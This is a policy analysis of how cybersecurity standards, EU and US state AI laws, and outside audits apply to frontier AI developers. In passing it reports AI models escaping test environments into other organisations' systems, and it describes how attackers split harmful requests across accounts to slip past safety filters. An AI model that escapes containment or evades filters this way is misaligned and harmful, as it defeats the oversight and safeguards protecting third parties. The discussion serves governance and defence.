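A company can meet every requirement and still be easy to attack. One five-point requirement is to correct system flaws in a timely manner. Under NIST's assessment guide, the company sets its own time limit, and the assessor checks whether the company meets it. If PrintDesk's company allows itself 30 days and always installs patches by day 29, it can meet the requirement, although the NCSC's Peter Haigh now advises patching within hours.

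The choice of what to assess can leave gaps too. Factory machinery and test equipment that cannot be fully secured count as "specialized assets". At Level 2 the company must list them and describe how it manages the risk, but the assessor does not test them against the other requirements. This is reasonable for a milling machine that would stop working if anyone updated its software, but an attacker can still use it to get into the network.

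The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, made a similar criticism when discussing the review in September. She wants the scheme to be more dynamic and less focused on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Skadden's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) reports that the department also asked suppliers which requirements meaningfully reduce risk. Both ideas are sound. A company can pass an assessment in March and switch off its monitoring in April, and an outside assessor might not return for three years.

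The case for the checklist is that good practice would still stop most attacks, as the NCSC found. NIST SP 800-171 requires much of that practice, including controlling who has access and fixing known flaws. MORSECORP's consultant found that the company had not met most of the requirements, so a more sophisticated standard would hardly have helped. The old list is a good place for such a company to start, as long as someone checks that it has done the work.

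## How standards reach developers of frontier AI

The main laws on frontier AI in the EU and the US states do not name a standard that developers must meet, whereas US law names one for toymakers. The EU lets developers follow a code of practice until formal standards exist. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Either approach can turn a voluntary document into a legal duty, but much of that duty depends on what developers write.

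### EU duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that supply "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which include most frontier models because they exceed the Act's compute threshold. Under Article 55, these companies must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), new models have had to comply since August 2, 2025, and older ones have until August 2, 2027.

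The act requires an "adequate" level of protection without defining it. A harmonised standard would supply the detail, as it would for toys, but none exists for these models. Bisconti and Galisai explain that a standard needs tests that independent laboratories can repeat with consistent results, but an AI model can respond differently each time it receives the same input. They suggest requiring measured properties, rather than individual responses, to stay stable. A standard for cyber tests could then limit how much a model's success rate may vary between laboratories, without requiring the model to write the same exploit each time.

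In the meantime, companies can follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, in which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out ten commitments on safety and security. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign has to show the European Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

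Signing the code gives a developer less protection than following a harmonised standard, which brings a presumption of conformity. The code states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". An earlier version, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), said the code might serve until a harmonised standard exists.

### What the code requires on cyber offence

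Every signatory must assess four specified risks, and "cyber offence" is one of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the code, includes the definition. It covers models that make it significantly easier to become an attacker or significantly increase the damage attackers can do, for instance by automating the search for vulnerabilities. Before releasing a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, a signatory would have to:

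1. Work out how the model could contribute to an attack, such as one on a hospital network.
2. Test the model at least as hard as the attackers in that scenario would push it, and normally have independent outsiders test it too.
3. Compare the results with measurable risk levels that the company has defined, leaving a safety margin for abilities the tests may have missed.
4. Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict access or hold the model back, then assess the risk again.
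5. Send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report with the results and the reasons for going ahead.

Under the code, 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations, about as long as the 30-day maximum for government access in President Trump's June order. Evaluators should also get the model version with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.

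Companies still choose their own risk levels. OpenAI, for example, could use its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, but it would have to justify that level to the AI Office. The office also receives at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation and can ask for more. This is an improvement on a framework that only the company interprets.

A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, or within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

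### The Commission's powers and its possible first cases

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, and restrict or recall them. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that models had reached outside systems during testing. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the act does not cover such testing because it exempts research.

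The code covers a model's whole life, including development before release, and one of its security measures is running models in isolated environments (sandboxes) so that they cannot copy themselves out. But a voluntary code cannot extend the act. If the lawyers are right, a signatory could break its promise to manage risks during development without breaking the law. The exemption would probably help a company much less if the escaped model was already on the market.

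### Delayed standards for high-risk systems

The AI Act also places duties on companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The supplier may not be the company that made the model. If a recruitment company builds a screening tool on Anthropic's model, Anthropic has the duties for models and the recruitment company has those for high-risk systems.

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards for high-risk AI systems. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) reports that the Commission had to revise the original deadline. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), by early 2026 only the draft on quality management, prEN 18286, had completed its public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. The main drafts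 on risk management, cybersecurity, data, bias, human oversight and accuracy had not reached that stage.

CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2026. To save time, they decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a successful enquiry vote. The Commission would still have to cite the finished standards before companies could rely on them.

Finishing these standards would do little to control cyber-capable models. The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, covers attacks on the screening tool and does not address whether the model inside it could attack others. Nannini and colleagues also do not list coding agents, the products closest to the hacking tools in this debate, as high-risk systems.

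### State laws that enforce a developer's own promises

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, and protects unreleased weights. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. DLA Piper (2026) finds the laws of California, New York and Illinois very similar, except that Illinois requires outside audits.

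| | Framework duty starts | Maximum penalty per violation | Notable difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | January 1, 2026 | $1 million | First of these laws |
| New York | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 1, 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yearly outside audit |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the penalties under the Illinois law. Most of the law takes effect a year before its framework and audit duties (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Only the state attorney general can enforce it.

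California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it will store its strongest model's weights only on servers that meet NIST SP 800-171, the security standard for defence contractors. Once the developer publishes the framework, California can penalise it for using a server that falls short, even though no state requires developers to use servers that meet that standard. The Federal Trade Commission enforces promises in a similar way when a company advertises that it meets a standard, but a company can choose not to advertise.

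The effect depends on the wording. If the developer writes that NIST SP 800-171 "informs" its security, a prosecutor has very little to enforce. According to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026), Illinois developers must explain how they comply with industry safety standards, but this does not oblige them to choose demanding ones. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the state encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practices.

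A developer can also weaken its commitments later, as long as it does so openly. California lets it change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 also covers less hacking than the EU code. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident and uses the same figures as the FRONTIER Act, so it too could miss a long series of smaller break-ins. The definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The EU code could cover a model that helps criminals with many small attacks, because it counts lower barriers for attackers as part of the risk.

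### Protecting model weights, from a research report to the law

A recommendation can change as it moves from a research report into law, as happened with the protection of model weights. In its report, the US research organisation RAND (2024) proposed five security levels after interviewing 32 experts, 14 of them at frontier AI companies. Security Level 3 (SL3) is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state hackers, and Level 5 most of their top-priority operations.

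RAND also listed minimum measures for each level. At SL3, a company manages its weights centrally, lets staff use them only through software that makes them hard to copy, and hires an elite outside team to try to break in. It also follows NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent. But RAND warned that its lists were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

Developers were already promising to match their security to the danger of their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated May 2025. The policy's "ASL-3" standard promised protection against most attackers but excluded sophisticated insiders, although RAND's SL3 covers insiders. METR, a research organisation that evaluates models, set a higher bar of at least SL3 in an early example framework for developers.

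| Document | Operative words | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAND's SL3, 2024 | "likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" | Nobody |
| Third draft of the EU code, March 2025 | "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" | Nobody |
| Anthropic's policy, May 2025 | "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" | Anthropic, by its own promise |
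| Final EU code, July 2025 | "define a goal that specifies the threat actors" | Companies that sign |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" | Large frontier developers, which must describe how they do this and then do it |

The third draft of the EU code came closest to turning RAND's SL3 into a rule, by making it the minimum security level. The final code dropped that minimum and mentions RAND only as an example of guidance that signatories can compare their security against. Signatories can now apparently choose any security goal they like.

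Developers have limited freedom in setting the goal, because it must cover insiders and "non-state external threats". The code's glossary defines these threats as operations comparable to those of about ten experienced professionals working for several months, with a budget of up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. SL3 is meant to stop a similar kind of attacker, so the final code kept much of SL3's purpose, although it no longer mentions SL3 by name.

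The detailed measures changed more. The code calls for a register of every device that stores the weights, strong encryption, and, at least every six months, a check of who has access. It also includes confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is using it, but only "as appropriate". RAND reserves this measure for Level 4. The code's list of measures does not include NIST SP 800-171. Signatories can replace many of the listed measures with others that achieve the same objective.

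The third draft also covered training code and algorithmic insights (the research ideas behind a model), but the detailed measures in the final version mostly protect the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a person can pass on some of these ideas in a brief conversation, and that leaks could make dangerous abilities easier to build. Leaving these insights out is therefore risky, even though they are harder to guard than a file.

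SB 53 covers the security of model weights, as RAND's report and Anthropic's policy do, but leaves out the security level, the description of the attacker and the list of measures. It is mandatory for large developers and carries a penalty, which neither document could impose. But it counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to tell California about the theft of a cyber-capable model that causes neither. The EU code lists weight theft as an example of a breach that signatories must report within five days.

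The EU code's minimum attacker may also be going out of date. At $168 a run, €1 million would pay for roughly 7,000 attacks like those GPT-6.2 Astra made on the Zero Energy network. Criminals cannot freely use a version of that model without safeguards, and a developer has defenders who would notice many of the attempts. But if open models match Astra during 2027, ten people with this budget could do far more than RAND's experts envisaged in 2024.

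### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A developer that must describe its use of international standards may cite ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. Autischer and colleagues explain that this is a management system standard. It covers how an organisation sets up, runs and improves its management of AI, and is not a technical specification for any particular system. A certificate therefore does not automatically show compliance with the AI Act.

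To certify a company, an auditor looks for things like a policy, clear responsibilities, a risk assessment procedure and records showing that staff follow it. Suppose the procedure requires a test for cyber misuse before each release. The company gives its model a written quiz about network security, the model does badly, and a manager records the risk as low. The company has followed its procedure and could keep its certificate, even if the model could break into a hospital's network when given tools and a day to work.

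The standard sets no limit on a model's hacking ability, no minimum rate for refusing attackers' requests and no required security level for its weights. A certificate covers only the activities within its stated scope, which might include a company's office assistant but not the training of its frontier models.

Autischer and colleagues rebuilt the emotion-recognition software from an art installation and assessed it against a catalogue of criteria from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. Technical tests exposed shortcomings, including inconsistent performance, that a review of documents could miss. This was one small system, but documents are likely to reveal even less about a general model whose hacking ability nobody specifically trained.

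An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is still useful evidence of how a company manages risk. A company that has put someone in charge of cyber misuse and keeps records of incidents will probably notice problems sooner. If it promises in its California framework to follow the standard, the state can enforce that promise, but the company would be committing to manage the risk without having to keep it below any particular level.

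### Whether developers end up writing their own rules

The main argument for codes is that they can adapt faster than statutes. Experts finished the EU code in nine months, while JTC 21 missed its deadline and California has kept the 10^26 threshold it took from a 2023 order. A code can also require "state-of-the-art" testing, so the requirement becomes more demanding as methods improve, even if no one amends the text.

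But numbers such as the €1 million budget stay fixed until someone revises them. The chairs who led the drafting asked the Commission for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Models took less than eight months to go from first completing one of AISI's simulated company networks to beating its hardest one, so a review every two years would be too slow for cyber risks unless the AI Office also issues guidance in between.

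Critics of the EU code disagree about who had too much influence. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, a group of EU lawmakers complained that most AI companies had reportedly received the full final draft while the European Parliament was not consulted. An industry association called the text overly prescriptive. Neither complaint shows that companies got SL3 removed. The drafters were independent experts who had consulted hundreds of participants.

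Developers' influence is clearer in the glossary, which defines best practice as what is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the companies the code regulates. If all of them protected model weights badly, that could still count as best practice. The code partly guards against this by saying that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, which it defines as going beyond best practice. The court in the 1932 tugboat case likewise held that an industry's usual practice does not determine what counts as reasonable care.

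The problem is worse under the state laws. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology raised it in a June 2026 commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, which builds on those laws. Khan objects that a developer would write both the framework and the report on its models, and decide what to redact from them. Khan suggests that developers file confidential, unredacted copies with a regulator. The EU code already requires this for frameworks, which signatories must send to the AI Office within five business days of approving them.

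Developers also influenced the Illinois law. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications and the protection of proprietary information. These concerns are reasonable, and lawmakers also heard from a safety group and the state's emergency agency.

A safety framework that a company writes for itself can still be better than none. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that several companies had never released one. Publishing a framework lets outsiders compare developers and see when a developer weakens its promises. But a law that punishes broken promises without setting a minimum gives a legally cautious company a reason to promise as little as possible.

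RAND studied how other high-risk industries enforce security standards and found four essentials: capable institutions, security requirements, compliance checks, and enforcement. The state laws provide for enforcement but leave most of the security requirements to the developer. The EU code does better because it specifies a minimum level of attacker to defend against and gives officials the developer's unredacted framework.

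A law could set the minimum level of attacker that developers must protect model weights against and let an expert body update the security measures, subject to a government veto like the one in the US toy law. Developers would still supply most of the technical detail, but they could not treat protection against criminals as optional.

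## What an outside audit can establish

If the law set a minimum level of security, someone would still have to check that developers met it, just as someone has to check that they keep their own promises. Six AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors, and several laws and bills call for outside checks. But an audit can range from an afternoon reading a policy document to years inside a company with access to all its models.

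### Four kinds of check

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and comparing its systems and practices with relevant standards. Both tasks require information that the developer does not publish. Other kinds of check are narrower in scope.

| Check | Question | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
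| Evaluation | What can the model do, or how well does a safeguard work? | AISI's Zero Energy test |
| Red-teaming | Can skilled people find a way to make it fail? | Specialists spend two weeks trying to jailbreak a model |
| Certification | Does it meet a particular standard, within the certificate's scope? | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for how a company manages AI |
| Audit | Are the company's claims true, and does it meet the criteria that apply to it? | An outsider checks that the company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results |

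An auditor can use evaluations and red-teaming as evidence. But an evaluation only produces a measurement, such as how often a model breaks into a test network. Someone must decide what result is acceptable before the audit starts, so that the auditor has criteria to compare the evidence with.

### What an auditor can say about one filter

Suppose a developer runs a filter on its servers that should block requests for working exploits. An auditor can confirm that the filter exists by reading its settings, asking the model for an attack on the hospital printing program PrintDesk, and checking that the filter blocks the request. This takes an afternoon, but it doesn't show whether the filter was blocking such requests the day before.

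The auditor needs records to confirm that the filter operated all year. Suppose engineers switched it off for nine days in August because it was blocking customers' ordinary work. An auditor who checks 25 random days of the year has about a 52% chance of missing all nine. A reliable log of every change to the filter would show the gap, so good records can matter more than a large sample.

Security auditors already separate these two claims. In SOC 2, a common type of American security report, a Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Some leading AI developers already get SOC 2 reports, according to Brundage and colleagues, but outside checks of risks specific to AI are much less developed.

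Neither type shows that the filter stops a capable attacker. Academics demonstrated that an attacker can split an attack into harmless-looking requests and send them from several accounts, and this method later appeared in real misuse. A filter that ran perfectly every day could still miss it. To test whether the filter stops capable attackers, the developer has to let a red team try to bypass it, and the result depends on the team's skill, time and budget. A finding that five specialists failed to bypass the filter in three weeks is therefore more useful than a finding that the filter is effective.

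Testers measuring what a model can do need generous access, but testers checking whether the company notices suspicious accounts must look like ordinary customers. They can't test the company's monitoring if their accounts are exempt from it.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The cost estimates are very rough.

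| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months on one system. Requests to several versions through an API, with filters on and off, and some internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring problem, assuming that the company's statements are true | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Partial access to models' internals, samples of training and test logs, decision records, interviews across the company | The company did what it said in the areas sampled | $1 million or more |
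| AAL-3, high | Years. Full access to all models, relevant staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | The company is very unlikely to be hiding a major training run or safety gap | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Adds checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections, by several independent teams | The claims hold even if the company is actively trying to deceive | Several million dollars a year |

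They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, meaning general models no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for leading companies, such as those whose models were within three months of the best at some point in the past year. They do not yet recommend AAL-3 or AAL-4 for anyone. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, so they want companies to run pilots. They think AAL-4 may eventually be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China. The scheme is for closed models, and only part of it suits open-weight ones.

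In the filter example, an AAL-1 auditor could confirm that the filter exists and try some attacks on it, but would largely take the company's word for what happened in August. An AAL-2 auditor would sample the records and might find the nine days. If the company had falsified its logs, only an auditor working at one of the two highest levels would have much chance of discovering it.

An accurate audit of one system can also give a misleading picture of the company. The version on public sale may have a good filter while a preview version for business partners has none, or the API may be secure while the weights sit on a poorly protected server. The intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 began in test environments, and an AAL-1 audit of a product on sale would probably have missed the weakness. This is a good argument for AAL-2 at both companies, but it would help only if the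 auditor chose to examine how the company isolates its tests.

Several people who wrote the paper work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they could benefit from more demand for audits. But the paper acknowledges that the cheapest level of audit establishes little. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits.

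### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It commits each company to four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. On December 3 the White House announced dates for them, according to CNA (2026), which lists SpaceX instead of xAI among the companies.

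| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes problems | December 31, 2026 |
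| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hire by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance |

The wording about hacking followed a series of accidents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that by September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

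The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. For now, a company that misses a deadline risks little more than embarrassment, although the Federal Trade Commission could act if a company falsely advertised that it had passed an independent audit.

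Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. That deadline would matter more than the dates that are set. Without it, a company could sign a contract on December 31 and receive its first report in 2028 without breaking its promise.

### Auditing before the standards exist

An auditor who starts on December 31 may have to wait a month for the minimum internal standards. Until then, the accord's only criterion is whether the controls are "operating as intended", which tests them against what the company intended. If a company intends its filter to block half of all requests for exploits, and it does, the control passes.

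The auditor can find better criteria elsewhere. California already holds large frontier developers to their published safety frameworks, so an auditor can check whether a company did what its framework says. The auditor can also check the further commitments made by companies that signed the EU code, and test a company's claim that it meets a security standard such as NIST SP 800-171. All this work could begin in the first week of January.

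The auditor cannot yet say much about how new controls perform over time. A control that starts on January 31, 2027, will not have a full year of records until the end of January 2028. An audit that finishes in spring 2027 could report that the control exists, that it worked for a few weeks, and whether a red team got past it.

The January standards may not help much, because they are internal and each company can write its own. Six auditors could therefore approve six very different levels of protection. The companies have promised to meet regularly to agree on shared standards, but the December announcement set no date for those standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also names no common auditor or single testing method.

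Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman checks companies' security and AI controls, objects in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord does not define who is qualified to conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai warns that a company short of time might ask its new auditor to help write the standards, and the auditor would later have to judge its own work. A company could also agree a narrow scope with a friendly evaluator, and customers might mistake the favourable report for approval of the whole system. Desai argues that model testers and traditional auditors have different skills, and that an assessment needs both.

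An auditor at another such firm, A-LIGN, also asks for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), partly to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both firms would gain from rules that favour established auditors, and Schellman sells the kind of accredited AI assurance that Desai recommends. Their complaints are still reasonable, because the gaps are plain from the accord's text and a trial in India measured what happens when careless auditors can undercut careful ones.

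### Who picks and pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

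Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
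2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones.

The other factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the study, the researchers had engineers repeat readings at some of these factories too. For particulate pollution from boilers, the auditors reported only 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. The auditors reported 73% of readings in a narrow band just below the limit, while the engineers found 19% there.

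Across all pollutants, about 29% of ordinary audit readings falsely showed that a factory met the standard, compared with about 5% under the new rules. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so better auditors joining the new scheme does not explain the result. The factories also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

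The trial tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat readings, for example, a factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor. The regulator also had real power, and in the year before the trial it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the factories at least once.

Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. But it had not introduced on-site rechecks by 2019, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which supported the study. Officials gave no reason, though 3ie suggests a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. Nobody has shown that the partial reform works as well as the full one.

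A second team can measure the smoke from a textile factory's boiler and get a comparable number, but two good red teams may reach different conclusions about the same AI filter. Rechecks would therefore suit factual claims best, such as whether the filter was on in August. AI auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised safety evaluators employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI, so few auditors would be available for random assignment.

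The small number of clients also makes it harder for an auditor to stay independent. In other fields, a common warning sign is that one client provides more than 10 or 15% of an auditor's fees. An AI auditor that worked only for the six signatories, at equal fees, would get about 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for urgent research into paying auditors through insurers, industry levies or funds run by a regulator, though they do not choose between these options. An insurer has a financial reason to want an accurate report, because it pays if the report is wrong.

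### Outside checks in AI law

The existing laws and proposals differ on whether they require an outside check and on who carries it out.

| Law or proposal | Outside check |
| --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | Independent evaluation of models, including after release, if the company can find qualified evaluators |
| California and New York | No outside audit |
| Illinois | Yearly audit of large developers from January 1, 2028 |
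| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Continuing assessments of the largest developers, including their internal use of models, by an organisation that the Commerce Department has licensed |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Evaluation by the government institute CAISI before release, plus periodic assessments |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Periodic evaluation by an outside organisation, which the developer may pay if the fee does not depend on the result |

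The EU code's exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it lets a shortage weaken the duty just when more models need checking. The code's outside check also focuses on models, whereas a full audit would cover the rest of the company too.

Anthropic's condition on fees is necessary but not sufficient. As Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor with a fixed fee can still worry that an unfavourable report will mean losing next year's contract. The FRONTIER Act's licences would help, because the department could refuse one to a careless organisation. OpenAI's blueprint most clearly stops developers from shopping for a friendly evaluator, because a government institute would do the main test, though the institute could not block a release.

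### What changed after Enron

The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. In 2000, Andersen had earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work, so an honest report could have cost it the other work as well as the audit.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that decides who may audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, approves the PCAOB's rules. The act also limited the other services that auditors may sell to companies they audit, and moved responsibility for hiring the auditor from managers to a committee of the board of directors.

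Under the law, audited companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Three former SEC chairmen testified that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally altered the incentives of outside auditors. Brundage and colleagues find that financial auditing still struggles with conflicts of interest and with a focus on procedure that can miss larger problems. They nevertheless recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation.

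The White House Accord borrows the board committee from financial auditing but has no equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). A committee can stop managers from hiding an unfavorable report, but it can't judge the quality of the auditor's work unless its members happen to be experts.

### A self-regulator for AI companies

An industry body may fill part of this gap. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton leads the government's task force on the accord. He used to chair the SEC, which supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the best-known American body of this kind.

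FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for brokerage firms, examines the firms, and can fine or expel them. The industry pays for it and supplies much of its expertise, so it can write detailed rules without waiting for Congress. This would be valuable for AI, where standards go out of date within months.

FINRA's authority comes largely from the law. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. If membership in an AI body were voluntary, a company facing a penalty could leave and keep selling its models.

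FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can easily steer it. If six AI companies ran the body that wrote their rules, they might agree on requirements that suit all six or that mainly burden newcomers. Steel manufacturers tried something similar when they packed the vote on the American electrical code.

BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) defends self-regulation if it is independent. It argues that letting the government look at a model is only review, and that accountability also requires standards, transparency and independent evaluation. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes for other industries, so it has a stake in the idea, but the distinction between review and accountability is sound. An AI body could meet those conditions if Congress made membership compulsory for frontier developers and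 gave a regulator a veto over the rules. Even then, a separate organisation should probably supervise the auditors, because otherwise the companies would collectively control the people who check them.

### When audits have worked

Critics of auditing worry that a bad audit is worse than none, because customers and officials relax when they see a favourable report. There is plenty of historical support for this worry. Gujarat's regulator trusted its auditors so little that it barely read their reports. Investors who relied on Enron's audited accounts lost their money. Brundage and colleagues partly blame the Boeing 737 MAX crashes on regulators who let Boeing certify too much of its own work.

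Even an honest audit can lead readers to assume more than the auditor checked. Financial auditors don't promise that a company is free of fraud, though many people believe a clean audit rules it out. Likewise, a hospital that reads "independently audited" on a model's website may assume that the model cannot help an attacker, when the auditor only confirmed that a filter was on. Audit reports need to state prominently their scope, their level of assurance, and what the auditor asked to see but did not get.

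Audit findings also need an expiry date. Within weeks of an audit, a developer may change its filters, its model or the tools the model can use. Brundage and colleagues propose that a finding should lapse automatically when something it depends on changes. A new certification scheme for AI agents moves in this direction. Desai writes that it includes technical retesting every quarter, and that the American accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company have paired it with SOC 2 reports.

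The same Gujarat auditors who misled the regulator under the old rules became much more truthful when the factory could not choose them, the fee covered the work, someone repeated their measurements and the regulator punished the worst polluters. Auditing therefore does not have to produce false assurance. Checks can sometimes be reliable even when companies pay for their own. Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, has long tested goods for the manufacturers that pay it. This can work when buyers avoid products without a trusted mark, because a lenient laboratory's mark would soon become worthless.

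Buyers of AI models cannot yet rely on an established mark of this kind, and under the accord each company chooses its own auditor. The accord's board committees can demand repairs, but no outside body has to check the audits or act on them. Rechecks would be the easiest of Gujarat's conditions to add. The British and American testing institutes could repeat a random fifth of each auditor's tests without warning, starting with simple facts such as whether a filter was running. The companies would have to agree, because the accord does not require them to allow such checks.
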